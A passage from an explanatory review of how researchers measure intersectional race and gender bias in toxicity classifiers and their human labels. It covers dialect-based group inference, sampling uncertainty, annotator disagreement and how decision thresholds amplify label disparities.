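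Researchers can also weight each person by the probability of belonging to each group, rather than assigning them to one. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that the resulting estimates can still be biased, and proposes reporting how they change under a range of assumptions about the bias. In its simulations, modest ranges were enough to include the true value.

### When the same words mark the group and trigger the flag

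The arithmetic above works only if the comments in the inferred group are typical of their real authors' groups. This is often untrue when researchers infer groups from text, because the words that mark a tweet as AAE may also raise its toxicity score. Blodgett and colleagues found altered spellings of swear words among the terms most closely associated with the African American vocabulary. Maronikolakis and colleagues used LIME, which estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, and found that variants of a racial slur used in African American vernacular pushed AAE tweets away from a neutral classification.

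An extreme example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a toxicity classifier wrongly flags 40% of harmless comments that contain a certain word and 5% of those that don't, regardless of who wrote them. Also suppose the word appears in 30% of harmless comments by Black men and 10% of those by other people.

| | Harmless comments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Black men | 15.5% |
| Other people | 8.5% |
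| Comments with the word | 40% |
| Comments without the word | 5% |

The true gap between the two groups of authors is 7 points, but a researcher who used the word to identify Black men would report a gap of 35 points. If the two populations were the same size, 75% of the inferred group would be Black men, more than the 62% above, but the measured gap would still be five times the true one.

The same problem can affect gender if, for instance, the classifier associates swearing with men. In the study by Maronikolakis and colleagues, the gender and hate speech classifiers also started from the same language model, BERT, so they may rely on some of the same features of a text.

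A large gap between AAE and SAE tweets may still reflect a real difference between dialects, and people who write in AAE do have those comments removed. But it is a mistake to treat this as the gap between Black and white people, because many of their comments contain none of the marked words.

Researchers can test for this problem by comparing tweets from the two groups that contain the same words. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, did this for selected keywords and found that the racial gap tended to persist, so those words alone did not explain it. Other words in the same tweets could still have influenced both scores. A stronger test uses self-reported race and gender, because group assignment then doesn't depend on the wording.

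### How uncertain a small group's rate is

Even with perfect knowledge of the authors, a small sample gives only a rough error rate. If a classifier wrongly flags 10% of a group's 250 harmless comments, the 95% confidence interval is:

10% ± 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 250) = 10% ± 3.7 points

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 14%. A gap is the difference between two uncertain rates, and an interaction combines four, so both are less certain than a single rate. The table assumes a rate of about 10% in every group.

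| Harmless comments per group | One group's rate | Gap between two groups | Interaction among four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | ±3.7 points | ±5.3 points | ±7.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | ±2.6 points | ±3.7 points |
| 4,000 | ±0.9 points | ±1.3 points | ±1.9 points |

Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many comments, and real datasets often have too few. In HateXplain, Maronikolakis and colleagues found 250 posts they could classify as both AAE and masculine, and some of those were hateful or offensive. The Davidson dataset has 3,157 such tweets, but fewer than 5% of them, about 150, are labeled neutral. A test set made from a tenth of the data would contain only about 15 neutral tweets, so one extra false positive would raise the false positive rate by almost 7 percentage points.

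The number of comments can also overstate the amount of evidence, because comments by the same person tend to resemble each other. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, reanalysed the word error rates of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings of Black and white men and women. When they treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence of an interaction between race and gender. But only 105 people had made the recordings. When they averaged the results for each speaker first, that evidence disappeared, while the separate effects of race and gender remained. Tweets have the same problem if a few authors wrote most of a group's sample.

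### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Chance makes some groups' measured rates too high and others' too low. A researcher who reports the gap between the highest and lowest rates selects the groups that chance has affected most. If a classifier's true false positive rate were 10% for every group, and each group had 250 harmless comments, the largest gap would still average about 4 percentage points with four groups and 8 with 40.

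Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six measures of differences between groups, including the largest pairwise gap and the ratio between the highest and lowest rates. In simulations of 5,000 people split equally into 5 to 150 groups, every measure overstated the true differences. For the same reason, with the same total number of comments, a classifier may seem more biased by language than by age simply because there are more languages than age groups.

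The researchers propose using the variance of the groups' rates, because its bias has a simple correction:

corrected variance = observed variance of the rates − average squared standard error

Confidence intervals for such a figure usually come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed data. This resampling adds a second layer of random variation, which needs its own correction. In simulations with 100 groups that all had the same true performance, the 95% bootstrap intervals never included the true variance of zero when the estimate was uncorrected or had only the first correction. With both corrections, the intervals included zero in more than 99% of runs.

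Lum and colleagues then examined a model that predicts income from census data. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rate between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero. There was too little data to tell whether the model treats the groups equally. The corrected variance also does not identify the worst-off group.

Chance variation and wrong assignments push a reported gap in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out, because their sizes depend on different things. Adding more comments reduces chance variation but does not change the effect of wrong assignments.

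### Borrowing strength from related groups

Auditors often drop small groups or merge them into a category such as "other", which can hide the people an intersectional audit should examine. Statistical models can instead estimate a small group's error rate partly from the rates of related groups. For example, if a classifier makes many errors for Black women and for white men, those rates give some information about Black men, who share race with the first group and gender with the second.

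Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, use this information in a hierarchical logistic regression. The model starts from an additive prediction on the scale of log-odds:

log-odds for Black men = baseline + effect of race + effect of gender + deviation

The deviation is the interaction. It starts at zero and moves away only as far as the data justify. The researchers tested the method on the census data and the COMPAS court data, neither of which contains online comments. They estimated differential fairness (ε), the ratio-based measure described earlier, from 1% of each dataset and compared the results with estimates from the full data. On the census data, the average error was 2.1 for the raw counts and 0.34 for the hierarchical model. On the COMPAS data, it was 0.54 for the raw counts, 0.39 for the hierarchical model, and 0.21 for an ordinary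 Bayesian logistic regression with no deviations.

Herlihy and colleagues use a different regression, which includes a term for each race, each gender and each combined group, and penalises large coefficients. With no penalty, the regression returns the raw rates, and with a very large one it gives every group the same average rate. Cross-validation selects a value in between. On hospital data with 32 groups by race, age and gender, the method estimated error rates much more accurately than the raw rates did, especially for groups of 25 patients or fewer.

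Both methods accept some bias in return for less random error. For the size of the bias, consider a simplified version in which the additive prediction is already known:

estimate = w × observed rate + (1 − w) × additive prediction

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the observed rate and τ is the typical size of a deviation. In the earlier example with opposite gender gaps, the observed rate for Black men is 20% and the additive prediction is 12%. If τ is 3 points and there are 50 comments by Black men, the estimate is only 13.8%, so most of the interaction disappears. With 1,000 comments, the estimate is 18.8%.

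The estimate of 13.8% would be sensible if large interactions were rare, but researchers auditing for interactions can't assume that they are. The data may not help much in choosing τ either. With two races and two genders, there is only one interaction from which to learn how large interactions usually are, so the estimate depends heavily on the researcher's initial assumption.

The choice of scale can also affect whether shrinkage raises or lowers an estimate. In the third classifier of the previous section, the false positive rate for Black men was 10%. Adding the differences gives a prediction of 8%, while multiplying the odds ratios gives 11.5%. A model that shrinks towards 8% therefore lowers the estimate for Black men, and one that shrinks towards 11.5% raises it.

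The effect appears in real combined groups in the speech recognition study. Black men had the highest word error rates and white women the lowest. The regression moved both towards the average, and moved them further when it treated each speaker as one observation. Herlihy and colleagues stress that finding no interaction among 105 speakers does not mean that none exists. An audit of a toxicity classifier should therefore publish the raw counts and their intervals next to any smoothed estimates. It should also test for an interaction separately, as Herlihy and colleagues do by checking whether adding interaction terms improves the model's fit.

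### Which groups to compare

An audit could include many attributes besides race and gender. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate that a European audit with nine ethnic backgrounds, twelve nationalities and four other attributes would have 2,592 groups, before counting age. *Unfairness in AI* (2022), on the Blog of the APA, describes the choice of how finely to divide people as a dilemma. An auditor who demands equality for every combination must keep dividing until only individuals are left, but one who stops earlier risks fairness gerrymandering.

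Wang and colleagues reply that knowledge of the setting should guide the choice of groups, as it did when Crenshaw examined race and sex. In their experiments, models trained with the most detailed labels for Asian and Pacific Islander groups did not always have the smallest gaps between those groups. For evaluation, however, they recommend using the finest groups available and reporting error bars and results for the larger groups as well. This resolves much of the dilemma, because an auditor can justify checking Black men without promising to check every conceivable group, but the auditor could still miss a group that nobody thought to name.

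Himmelreich and colleagues share the objection that Kearns and colleagues' weighting neglects small groups. With a tolerance of 0.01, even the worst possible error rate passes for a group that makes up less than 1% of the data. They add that collecting more data on a group can turn a pass into a fail. A gap of 70 points counts as 0.007 when the group makes up 1% of the data, but as 0.14 when it makes up 20%.

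They suggest asking whether a classifier is good enough for every group, instead of whether it is equally good for all. Suppose a false positive rate of up to 10% is acceptable, and the measured rate is 8% on 250 harmless comments by Black men. The 90% confidence interval runs from 5.2% to 10.8%. An "optimist", who presumes the classifier is acceptable until the data show otherwise, would pass it, but a "pessimist", who demands evidence that it is acceptable, would not pass it.

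For content moderation, the pessimist's test seems safer, since the optimist's is very easy to pass with little data. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 of 15 harmless comments, a rate of 20%, would still pass the optimist's test. But using a single limit for everyone can hide large gaps between groups. With enough data, a classifier with a false positive rate of 1% for white women and 9% for Black men would pass both tests, so an auditor should also report the gap.

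Some critics doubt that comparing subgroups captures intersectionality. Kong (2022), in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, distinguishes the weak sense of fairness that prevails in research from a stronger one. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023) builds on her observation that papers on AI fairness often treat fairness between subgroups as if it were the whole of intersectionality. On this view, intersectionality concerns how racism, sexism and other systems of power work together, and a table of error rates by race and gender leaves those systems out.

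Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most fairness measures would give the same result if someone swapped the labels "Black women" and "white men", even though the two groups have very different histories. They propose also checking whether a model preserves an existing ranking of groups. In one experiment on income data, four of five fairness methods reduced the largest gap in true positive rates from 13.9 points to between 2.8 and 6.7. But on average, all five still ranked the group with the highest share of high earners above the group with the lowest.

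Comparing error rates is still useful, although the criticism limits what a gap can prove. Crenshaw's own account of *DeGraffenreid* relied on the hiring record for Black women, which was hidden in the figures for women as a whole. Error rates for combined groups can reveal a similar pattern in a toxicity classifier, but explaining it requires other evidence, such as who labelled the training data and how they judged it.

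## Bias in the human labels

A classifier trained on biased labels can learn to make mistakes that a test with similarly biased labels won't detect. Researchers have therefore examined whether annotators label tweets by Black men more harshly than other tweets, although the researchers usually have to infer each writer's race and gender.

### Labels on tweets by African American men

In *Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets*, Kim, Ortiz and colleagues (2020) compared labels across combinations of race and gender. They used the public version of the Founta dataset, which has 99,996 tweets, or 91,951 without duplicates. They inferred race from dialect, and gender and political party from other features of the wording, so "African American male" describes a tweet's language and not necessarily its author.

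The researchers compared how often each group's tweets carried each label, and resampled the data 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. Annotators labeled African American tweets "abusive" far more often than white tweets, and gender made little difference. They labeled African American male tweets "hateful" much more often than the other three groups' tweets, but labeled African American female tweets "hateful" only slightly more often than white tweets.

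They then fitted two logistic regressions. One included race, gender and their interaction, and the other also controlled for party, in case annotators judged some political views more harshly. Annotators were as much as 3.7 times as likely to call a tweet abusive if it was African American. For the hateful label, the likelihood was up to 77% higher if the tweet was both African American and male. The pattern was the same in both regressions.

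The 77% figure is ambiguous. The paper presents it as a comparison with the other groups, but the regression has separate terms for race, gender and their interaction. If 77% is the interaction term alone, the full gap between African American men and white women is larger. Counts from the same dataset, given below, make this reading plausible.

Kim and colleagues caution that their evidence is correlational and that their regressions may leave out other influences on the labels. Their gender classifier was also right only about 70% of the time. They think the racial difference is too large for its mistakes to explain, but that these mistakes could affect the 77% figure. Random mistakes would shrink an interaction, as the earlier calculation showed, but mistakes linked to the wording of the tweets could create one.

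These label rates would be the same if every hateful label in the dataset were correct, so they don't measure labeling errors. Kim and colleagues argue that such an imbalance would give the groups different false positive and false negative rates, which is plausible, but they did not train or test a toxicity classifier.

### The same comparison in three datasets

Maronikolakis and colleagues compared the same four groups in the Founta, Davidson and HateXplain datasets. They renamed Founta's "abusive" and "normal" labels "offensive" and "neutral" to match the others. The table shows the percentage of each group's posts that received each label.

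| Dataset | Label | AAE masculine | AAE feminine | SAE masculine | SAE feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Hateful | 27.9 | 8.8 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| | Offensive | 53.8 | 69.4 | 7.6 | 11.4 |
| | Neutral | 18.3 | 21.8 | 86.9 | 86.2 |
| Davidson | Hateful | 6.8 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| | Offensive | 88.5 | 88.0 | 19.4 | 47.8 |
| | Neutral | 4.7 | 6.8 | 77.0 | 50.0 |
| HateXplain | Hateful | 19.4 | 5.6 | 34.4 | 16.0 |
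| | Offensive | 21.3 | 50.0 | 24.0 | 25.1 |
| | Neutral | 59.4 | 44.4 | 41.6 | 58.9 |

In Founta, the interaction for hateful labels is:

27.9 − 8.8 − 5.5 + 2.4 = 16 points

If race and gender had only separate effects, the differences would predict a hateful label on 11.9% of AAE masculine tweets, instead of 27.9%. The interaction is also positive as an odds ratio:

(27.9/72.1 ÷ 8.8/91.2) ÷ (5.5/94.5 ÷ 2.4/97.6) ≈ 1.7

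The dataset has 971 AAE masculine and 787 AAE feminine tweets, which gives 95% confidence intervals of about 12.5 to 19.5 points for the gap and 1.2 to 2.3 for the odds ratio, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The odds ratio is close to the 1.77 implied by Kim and colleagues' figure, but the raw gaps are much larger. AAE masculine tweets are labeled hateful three times as often as AAE feminine tweets and almost twelve times as often as SAE feminine tweets.

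Most of this interaction comes from whether annotators labeled toxic tweets as offensive or as hate speech. They labeled 69.4% of AAE feminine tweets offensive, compared with 53.8% of AAE masculine ones. When both labels count as toxic, the rates are 81.7% for AAE masculine tweets and 78.2% for AAE feminine tweets, compared with 13.1% and 13.8% for the SAE groups. The interaction falls to 4 points, with a margin of error almost as large, while the racial gap is more than 60 points for both genders. A site that used such labels to remove all toxic tweets would remove AAE tweets by men and women at similarly high rates, but one that removed only hate speech would remove far more of the men's tweets.

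The interaction for hateful labels nearly disappears in the Davidson dataset (0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 2). Annotators labelled 88% of AAE tweets offensive in both the feminine and masculine groups. Gender made a large difference only among SAE tweets, where they labelled 48% of the feminine group offensive and 19% of the masculine group.

Part of the pattern is reversed in HateXplain. AAE masculine posts are labeled hateful less often than SAE masculine posts (19.4% against 34.4%), and they are also labeled toxic less often overall. The interaction for hateful labels is −4.6 percentage points as a difference but 1.5 as an odds ratio, so its direction depends on the scale. Sampling error could account for either value.

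The HateXplain figures may rest on very few posts. The paper lists 240 AAE feminine posts and reports that 5.6% of them are hateful, but no whole number of posts out of 240 gives that percentage, since 13 would be 5.4% and 14 would be 5.8%. All three percentages for this group would fit a total of 18 posts, with eight neutral, nine offensive and one hateful.

The four groups also leave out many tweets, because Maronikolakis and colleagues assigned a gender only when their classifier was confident. In Founta, 1,758 of the 4,177 AAE tweets are in a combined group. The neutral rate is 18.3% for the masculine group and 21.8% for the feminine group, but only 13.2% for all AAE tweets. By subtraction, only about 8% of the AAE tweets without an assigned gender are neutral, and about 16% are hateful. The hateful rate for AAE men could be quite different if researchers knew who wrote those tweets.

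### From dialect to false positives

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied race without gender, but traced the disparity from the labels into trained models. The correlation between a tweet's African American English (AAE) score and its label was 0.42 for the offensive label in the Davidson dataset and 0.35 for the abusive label in Founta. It was much weaker for each dataset's most serious label, at 0.14 in Founta and slightly below zero in Davidson.

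In Founta, the link between AAE and the hateful label depends largely on one reclaimed slur. When the researchers left out tweets that contained it, the correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05, an effect no other word had. The correlation between AAE and the abusive label rose slightly.

The same word might explain much of the result for African American men. If gender classifiers associate it with men, they will tend to put tweets containing it in the AAE masculine group, and the group's high rate of hateful labels will partly reflect how annotators treated one word. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Maronikolakis and colleagues report results that exclude these tweets. The disparity would still matter to the men whose friendly tweets annotators labeled hateful, but its cause would be much narrower than a general suspicion of Black men.

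Sap and colleagues next trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on tweets held out from training. The Davidson model wrongly labelled 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of non-offensive tweets in white-aligned English, their comparison dialect. The Founta model wrongly labelled 26.0% of non-offensive AAE tweets abusive, compared with 4.5% of non-offensive white-aligned tweets. The models also missed toxic tweets at different rates for the two dialects. Among tweets that annotators had called offensive or hateful, the Davidson model labelled 7.9% of the white-aligned ones harmless, but only 1.1% of the AAE ones.

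These are errors for a single attribute, and they are not quite false positive rates as defined earlier. "Non-offensive" includes tweets that annotators labelled hate speech, so some of the errors put a hateful tweet in a milder category. By Maronikolakis and colleagues' counts, more than half of the non-offensive AAE tweets in the Davidson dataset are hateful, and a test set of Sap and colleagues' size would contain only about 80 non-offensive AAE tweets, including the hateful ones. The gap is too large to be chance, but 46% is a rough figure. The true rate for harmless tweets could also be higher, because the test counts a wrong flag as correct whenever annotators made the same mistake.

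The researchers also tested the models on ordinary tweets, using two collections without toxicity labels. One has 56 million tweets grouped by dialect. The other has 5.4 million tweets from survey participants, including 374 who reported being African American and 3,184 who reported being white. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the label, which is closer to a flag rate than to an error rate.

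| Label and training data | How authors were grouped | African American | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive (Davidson) | Dialect | 38.7% | 18.5% |
| Offensive (Davidson) | Self-reported race | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| Abusive (Founta) | Dialect | 24.6% | 11.4% |
| Abusive (Founta) | Self-reported race | 10.8% | 7.4% |

When dialect is used as a proxy for race, both models give African American tweets about twice the probability they give white ones. With self-reported race, the ratio is about 1.5, and the gap in percentage points shrinks by at least about two thirds. The smaller figure better reflects how the models treat Black people. Similarly, in December 2018, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.45 with African American English in the Founta dataset, but only 0.04 with self-reported African American race.

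### What could produce the disparity

How researchers collect tweets explains part of it. Every tweet in the Davidson dataset contains a listed hate speech term, and annotators labelled 93% of the AAE ones offensive. Yet the model trained on that dataset gave AAE tweets in the much broader collection an average probability of 39%. HateXplain draws partly on Gab, a network known for far-right groups, which may be why so many of its SAE masculine posts carry the hateful label. A comparison between groups within such a dataset is weak evidence of how often each group writes hateful posts in general.

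Differences in the labels may also reflect real differences in content. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, but they acknowledge that testing this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms. Even if they are right about tweets in general, the tweets in a particular dataset could differ in toxicity. Kim and colleagues controlled for party but not for topic, so their regression cannot show whether annotators judged the same kind of message more harshly or correctly labelled messages that differed in content.

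Annotators may misread a dialect they don't speak. This is a particular concern for the Founta dataset, since few of its annotators were in the United States. Sap and colleagues tested whether information about dialect or race changes people's judgements. They selected 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets, about 350 of them in AAE, and collected five ratings of each tweet in each of three conditions. One set of workers saw only the tweet, another saw the tweet and its likely dialect, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. The workers were all in the United States, according to the University of Washington's Allen School, and about three quarters were white.

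| AAE tweets rated offensive ("yes") | Tweet only | With likely dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offends the worker | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced the workers' belief that a tweet could offend someone, but only information about race significantly reduced their own offence. The significance tests used average scores, with "maybe" counted as half. On that scale, the first row falls from 0.55 to 0.44 in both conditions. The Allen School's account of the study presents these averages as percentages of tweets, which overstates how many the workers called offensive.

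The experiment shows that context can change labels, but not exactly why. The instructions also told workers that certain words are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them, and gave labelled examples. Some workers may have learned about the dialect, while others may have done what the instructions suggested or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Workers weren't told the author's gender, so the results can't explain why annotators label AAE masculine tweets hateful more often than AAE feminine ones.

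Kim and colleagues suspect that annotators' labels reflect a stereotype of Black men as threatening and criminal, and cite research on how American media portray them that way. The higher rate of hateful labels for AAE masculine tweets in Founta fits this idea, but a single slur could also explain it, and a general stereotype should have produced a clearer interaction in the Davidson dataset too. An experiment could test the idea by telling some annotators that a man wrote an AAE tweet and telling others that a woman wrote the same tweet. Kim and colleagues noted in 2020 that experimental evidence on combined identities was still lacking.

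### How labels vary with the annotator

If prejudice or unfamiliarity affects labels, different people should label the same post differently. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 American crowd workers to rate 15 posts. They also asked 173 workers to rate a larger set of 571 posts, collecting six ratings for each. In the larger set, conservative annotators rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did. The gap in racism ratings was especially large for posts containing the reclaimed slur.

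The researchers also measured racist beliefs with a standard questionnaire. In the study with 641 workers, those with higher scores tended to rate anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and, very slightly, to rate AAE posts as more racist (a correlation of 0.09). Their labels could therefore lead a classifier to miss abuse of Black people and, to a smaller extent, to wrongly flag what Black people write.

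Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE posts. This counts against a simple version of the unfamiliarity explanation, in which Black annotators would recognise harmless AAE that white annotators misread. But these annotators were all American, unlike most of Founta's. In the study with 641 annotators, the AAE posts also contained no swear words or slurs, which seem the most likely to be misunderstood.

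In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control group who were neither rate the same 25,500 news comments from Civil Comments. Each comment received five ratings from each group. African American and control raters did not differ significantly in how often they called comments toxic. Compared with African American raters, control raters had 6% lower odds of labelling a comment an identity attack, 29% lower odds of labelling it a threat and 7% higher odds of labelling it an insult.

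Groups of raters with similar average ratings overall can still judge individual comments in opposite ways. On 12.4% of comments, the average toxicity ratings of the African American and control groups differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. With only five ratings from each group, some gaps this large would occur by chance, but 71% of the comments with such gaps mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the groups agreed. All the African American raters but none of the control raters objected to a comment saying a news story had omitted that a killer was Black and the victims were white. The opposite happened with a sarcastic comment that a suspect was not brown enough to count as a terrorist.

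In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), three members of the group a post was about and three outsiders judged whether the post would be toxic to that group. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings to posts about Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people. If group members are the better judges, outsiders' labels would mark harmless posts about some groups as toxic and miss abuse of others.

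The posts in ModelCitizens mention a group, but a language model wrote them, so the result doesn't explain labels on tweets by Black men. It doesn't cover combined groups either, because the annotators who rated posts about Black people included men and women, but the researchers compared them as one group with everyone else. Goyal and colleagues placed raters who were both African American and LGBTQ in only one of the two groups.

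### Annotators' combined identities

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) examines race and gender together, using ratings from the DICES data. The 252 raters judged 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Between 60 and 104 people rated each conversation as safe, unsafe or unsure on a long list of questions, and one "unsafe" answer made the overall rating unsafe. The raters judged chatbot replies rather than comments, but each conversation had far more raters than the usual three to five per item.

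The statistical model gives every rater and every conversation its own baseline, so that one severe rater does not make a whole group look severe. It then estimates the effects of race, gender and their interaction, along with age and education. The table shows the interaction for three groups of women as odds ratios. A value below 1 means the group gave fewer unsafe ratings than the separate effects of race and gender predict.

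| Raters | Interaction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| East Asian women | 0.47 | 0.23 to 0.93 |
| South Asian women | 1.56 | 0.87 to 2.83 |
| Black women | 0.75 | 0.36 to 1.57 |

Only the interaction for East Asian women, an odds ratio of 0.47, has an interval that excludes 1. Homan and colleagues also describe a strong effect for South Asian women, which is likely but less certain. For Black women, the data are consistent with a large interaction in either direction. When the interaction is combined with the separate terms for race and gender, East Asian women's odds of rating a conversation unsafe are about 48% lower than white men's. Homan and colleagues interpret the 0.47 alone as East Asian women being 53.5% less likely than white men to give that rating, which leaves out the separate terms. Adding all the interactions barely improved the model's predictions.

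As with the news comments, averages can hide strong disagreement on particular items. Black raters as a whole were not clearly stricter than white raters. But when a user mentioned looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully, 70% of Black raters called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of white raters.

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) applied a similar method to comments. They analysed a hate speech dataset with 1,385 annotators and an offensiveness dataset with 262, and included hundreds of text features as well as the annotators' characteristics. No annotator characteristic, including race and gender, had a clear effect by itself in either dataset. Most of the clear effects came from the text, such as the number of slurs or hateful words. Some depended on both the text and the annotator. For example, hateful words raised older annotators'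 ratings more than younger annotators' ratings.

An earlier analysis of the offensiveness dataset had found demographic effects. Maurer and colleagues suggest that these may have disappeared in their own analysis because their model lets each annotator be generally strict or lenient. Their method also deliberately pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it could miss a modest difference between groups. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) instead examines comments on which annotators split into opposing camps. It links this polarisation to annotators' ethnicity in all but one of the datasets it tests, with African American annotators standing out, and to gender in two. The two results are compatible, because a group can disagree with others about particular comments without being stricter on average.

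As in the speech recognition study, the number of people matters more than the number of observations. The DICES data contain more than 100,000 rater-conversation pairs, but only 30 of the raters were Black, and fewer were Black women. Most toxicity datasets do not allow even this comparison, because they include only one majority label for each comment and no information about the raters.

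## Whether models amplify the disparities in their labels

A classifier trained on labels that treat one group more harshly can copy, enlarge or shrink that disparity. Strictly speaking, only enlarging it is bias amplification, but some researchers use the term more loosely. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) mentions that bias "could be amplified" for combinations such as masculine and AAE, which seems to mean that a combined group can fare worse than its constituent groups. Labels can already contain that kind of disparity before anyone trains a model.

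### Copying, enlarging and shrinking

Suppose Black men and white men each write 1,000 comments, and 100 comments from each group are toxic. Annotators label all 200 toxic comments correctly, but they also label 100 harmless comments by Black men as toxic. As a result, 20% of Black men's comments are labeled toxic, compared with 10% of white men's, a disparity of 10 percentage points. The table shows what three models trained on such labels might do.

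| Model | Black men's comments flagged | White men's comments flagged | Gap in flag rates | False positive rate for Black men, annotators' labels | False positive rate for Black men, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the disparity | 200 | 100 | 10 points | 0% | 11.1% |
| Enlarges it | 260 | 80 | 18 points | 7.5% | 17.8% |
| Shrinks it | 140 | 100 | 4 points | 0% | 4.4% |

The first model flags exactly the comments that annotators labelled toxic, so an audit using their labels would find no errors for either group and therefore no error gap. But the model wrongly flags 100 of the 900 harmless comments by Black men and none of the harmless comments by white men.

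The third model flags all the toxic comments and only 40 of the 100 mislabelled as toxic, so it treats Black men better than the other models do. But judged by the annotators' labels, it appears to miss 30% of toxic comments by Black men and none by white men. An auditor who trusted those labels might try to make the model flag more comments by Black men.

*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) evaluated models on medical images against two sets of labels, one more reliable than the other. The less reliable set misstated the true disparities between age groups, a distortion the paper calls the "Biased Ruler" effect. Training on the less reliable labels also amplified the bias.

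An auditor of a toxicity classifier therefore needs a second, more trustworthy set of labels, for example from annotators who know the dialect. This set may not have to be large. *Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Classification* (2023) proves that a small unbiased sample can reveal how much each group's data has been distorted, even when people belong to several groups. However, the proof concerns positive examples that are missing from the data, not mislabelled ones. It also models the distortion more as separate effects for each identity than as an interaction between identities, so the method might not recover a distortion that affects only Black men.

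Amplification and error rates are related in a simple way. If every quantity is a share of all the group's comments, then:

flag rate = rate of toxic labels + wrong flags − missed toxic comments

A classifier widens the gap between two groups if its wrong flags exceed its misses by more in the group with more toxic labels. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) applies this breakdown of errors to automated scoring of students' work, where a model amplifies the gap when it gives too many high scores to students who are not English learners and too few to English learners.

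A model can therefore have very unequal error rates without amplifying the disparity in its labels. Suppose annotators label 930 of one group's 1,000 comments toxic and 400 of another's. A model misses 35 toxic comments in the first group and wrongly flags 35 of the 70 others. In the second group, it misses 54 and wrongly flags 54 of 600. The flag rates match the label rates, at 93% and 40%, but the false positive rates are 50% and 9%. The error gap that Sap and colleagues found in their Davidson model was almost this large, and by itself it does not show amplification.

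### How a threshold changes a disparity

The simplest cause of amplification is the threshold that turns scores into decisions. Suppose a model can distinguish AAE from SAE but can detect nothing else useful about a comment. If annotators labelled 60% of AAE comments and 20% of SAE comments toxic, the model's best estimate is 0.6 for every AAE comment and 0.2 for every SAE comment. These scores reproduce the label disparity exactly. But a threshold of 0.5 flags all the AAE comments and none of the SAE ones, so a gap of 40 percentage points becomes a gap of 100.

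The same threshold can also remove a disparity. If annotators had labelled only 40% of AAE comments toxic, the model would flag none of them, and a gap of 20 points would fall to zero.

Training usually rewards accuracy, which favours this all-or-nothing result. In the first case, a classifier that flags every AAE comment matches 60% of the labels. If it instead flagged a random 60% of those comments, it would preserve the label rate but match only 52% of the labels on average.

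Real classifiers can use evidence besides dialect, but the effect remains when that evidence is weak. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, calculated how often the most accurate possible classifier would predict the more common of two labels. In one of their examples, 75% of cases have that label, and the features of the two classes overlap heavily, with averages only half a standard deviation apart. Their formula implies that the classifier predicts the more common label about 99% of the time. In a real dataset on drug use, 78% of people had the more common label, and a simple model predicted it for about 90%. When the two labels are equally common, the most accurate possible classifier does not favour either.

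These figures compare all predictions with all labels rather than comparing groups, but the same thing can happen within a group. Annotators labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the Davidson dataset offensive or hateful, so learning to identify the harmless ones would improve a model's accuracy very little.

For combined groups, a threshold can create an interaction that is absent from the labels. Suppose again that a model recognises only the group, and that annotators labelled the comments at these rates:

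| Authors | Labelled toxic | Flagged at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who write in AAE | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Women who write in AAE | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| Men who write in SAE | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Women who write in SAE | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Interaction | 0 points | 100 points | 0 points |

In the labels, writing in AAE adds 25 points and being a man adds 10, with no interaction. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags only men who write in AAE. At 0.4, it flags everyone who writes in AAE, and the interaction disappears. The example is extreme, but it shows that an interaction in a model's flags does not prove that annotators singled out Black men.

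### Why models lean on group cues

How much of a label disparity reaches a model's scores depends on how clearly a comment's wording reveals the author's group. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives an equation for male and female applicants, which amounts to this:

inherited bias = difference in label bias between the groups × how clearly the features reveal the group

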